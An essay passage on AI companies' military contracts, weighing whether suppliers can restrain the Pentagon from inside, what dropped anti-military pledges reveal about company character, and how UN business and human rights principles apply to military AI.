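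Some supporters of military work think a careful supplier makes the military more careful, because the supplier can warn officials directly and write limits into the contract. Anthropic gave similar reasons for its 2025 contract, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted to help set norms for national security work. CSET's *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024) lists an op-ed in which Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco defended OpenAI's project with Anduril.

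The military can also influence AI companies through the people they hire. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, partly to help its own teams understand "the operational needs" of security institutions. People with this experience may know better than engineers how safety reviews get skipped in wartime. They may also naturally start from the military's needs. Their careers alone don't show which effect is stronger.

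A company's influence over the Pentagon depends largely on how easily the Pentagon can replace it. If replacing it is easy, threatening to leave has little force, but staying out also achieves little. Many companies stay away for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) draws on surveys and interviews with business leaders and finds that the way the Pentagon writes contracts is a significant consideration. A national commission had already concluded that the department's slowness and bureaucracy made it irrational for many start-ups to try to work with it. If the Pentagon makes its contracts easier, more companies will compete for the work and each will have less bargaining power.

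Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether restraint from inside works.

| What to look for | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier warns that a use is unreliable | The military delays or drops the use | The military goes ahead and the supplier keeps supplying |
| A contract comes up for renewal | Limits stay or become stricter | Limits loosen each time |
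| A supplier refuses a lawful use | It keeps the contract | It loses the contract, or no supplier ever refuses |
| Investigators compare mistakes | Fewer than with a less careful supplier's model | As many or more |

The public evidence on whether a supplier can maintain limits on military use is thin and mixed. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two bans until early 2026, which suggests that a supplier can maintain a limit for a while, but it then excluded the company for keeping them. OpenAI obtained stronger wording on domestic surveillance in March 2026 after a public backlash, so outside pressure was probably a major reason for the change.

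The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" could support either answer. If the Pentagon removed the phrase because OpenAI objected, as OpenAI told The Intercept, then a supplier improved a contract by working with the military. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. An unredacted copy of the signed contract would show whether the phrase was removed.

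The most important comparison is between what the military did with a careful supplier and what it would have done with another, and nobody outside government can make it. An inspector with access to the logs could at least check whether officials acted on suppliers' warnings, and could publish how often they did without revealing the operations. Until someone does this, suppliers can reasonably hope to restrain the military from inside, but that hope is too weak to justify accepting very broad terms.

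### What a dropped pledge is worth as evidence

Critics also see the deleted bans as evidence of the companies' character. A harsher version of Alex Turner's criticism of Google is that a company never acted on principle if it drops a pledge once keeping it becomes expensive. Two sources with inside knowledge of OpenAI made similar accusations to Biddle. One, a former employee, thought that the company's talk of national security was about "sucking up to the administration" and that the desire to win the race drove its decisions.

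In Michael Spence's 1973 model of job-market signaling, employers can infer something about a worker's ability from a degree because less able people find it harder to earn one. If everyone could get a degree without effort, employers could infer nothing from it. Similarly, a company's promise not to arm anyone is no evidence of its commitment when no army is offering to buy its products.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are principled and half are opportunists, and that all of them pledge to avoid military work while keeping the pledge costs them no money. An observer who hears the pledge should still think there is a 50% chance that a given developer is principled. Then the Pentagon offers contracts. If 90% of the principled developers and 20% of the opportunists keep their pledge, a developer that keeps it has an 82% chance of being principled, and one that drops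 it has an 11% chance.

That result depends on the pledge being a good one. Suppose instead that it was so broad that it banned harmless work, and that 60% of the principled developers also dropped it. A developer that dropped the pledge would then have a 43% chance of being principled, which is not far below the observer's starting estimate, so dropping a bad pledge is weak evidence about a developer's character.

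OpenAI's old ban on military use was probably too broad, since it could have ruled out cyber defence and payroll. Amodei describes a similar problem with Anthropic's own safety policy. He says a company with a rigid list of requirements can spend 95% of its effort on those that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. He was writing about safety tests, but a ban on military work can have the same fault.

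This defence requires the company to announce the change, give its real reason and keep the parts of the rule that the reason does not affect. A company that changes the rule without saying so has broken its promise, even if its reason was good. Meta did reasonably well by this standard, because it announced its exemption for allied governments and named them. OpenAI did not mention the military in its January 2024 changelog. Google did not mention the deleted list in its 2025 announcement, and the need to compete hardly explains why it dropped its promise on human rights.

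A pledge that was later broken can still have been evidence of a company's intentions when it was made. Google's list seems to have cost it the chance of a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018, so it was a costly signal at the time. A company can be sincere and still change its mind, its managers or its business a few years later. Biddle recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker there were "some things we will never do with the Department of Defense". Altman may well have meant it, but he did not specify the things, so nobody can say whether OpenAI has since done one of them.

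An action that loses a company money can be misleading evidence of its motives, too. Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it gained users and praise. The refusal is still good evidence, because Amodei could not have counted on those gains to cover the losses the company expected.

### The rights of everyone affected

The human rights view starts with the people a product might harm:

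1. Everyone has the same basic rights, whatever their nationality.
2. Companies should not contribute to violations of those rights, even where national law allows it.
3. Military AI can contribute to violations far from the country that buys it.
4. A developer's limits should therefore protect foreigners as well as its customer's own citizens.

The main authority for this view is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses. They should also try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products through a customer, even if they did not contribute to the harm. This responsibility applies wherever a company operates and goes beyond obeying local law. In an armed conflict, companies should also respect international humanitarian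 law, the rules that govern how armies fight.

Under the principles, a company should carry out due diligence by working out whom its product might harm, acting on what it finds, tracking the results and reporting on them. If a customer causes harm, the company should use whatever influence it has to stop the harm. If it has too little influence and cannot get more, it should consider ending the relationship.

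By this standard, it is hard to defend a ban that covers only surveillance of Americans, or a promise to follow the customer's law if that law gives foreigners little protection. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights applied similar reasoning to Google in 2025. It doubted that current models could reliably distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians, as humanitarian law requires of armies. It wanted Google to justify its change of policy and explain its safeguards in detail.

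The Guiding Principles are not binding law, so a company can ignore them without facing a court. A more serious difficulty is that humanitarian law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. A rights-based approach cannot forbid every product that helps to harm someone, or nobody could arm a country defending itself. States also disagree about how far their human rights duties extend to people abroad.

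The principles don't forbid selling to armies, but under them a supplier should find out whether its customer respects the rules, and act if it doesn't. Supplying an air defence system that protects a city would probably meet this standard easily. An agreement would be much less likely to meet it if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the product and has no right to object.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle. The principles call for consulting the people a product may affect, but no army will let a developer ask villagers about a planned air strike. The principles allow substitutes, such as consulting independent experts and human rights groups. A developer could consult these groups before signing a contract, using past wars as a guide, and publish what it learned without revealing secrets. It could also ask for independent inspectors with security clearances, whose findings would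 count in the decision to renew the contract.

Others outside the United States want rules that do not depend on companies. In 2023, Pope Francis called for an international treaty to regulate AI. The Holy See has opposed autonomous weapons since at least 2013 and renewed its call for a global moratorium in February 2026, according to the brief by the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists. A treaty would give some protection to people who cannot vote in U.S. elections and have no contract with OpenAI, but only if the countries with the most advanced weapons joined and obeyed it.

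The Guiding Principles also say that victims should have access to a remedy, such as compensation or an apology. Victims would have to know that a developer's model was involved before they could seek a remedy from that developer. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school in Minab, and the families of the children who died there are even less likely to find out.
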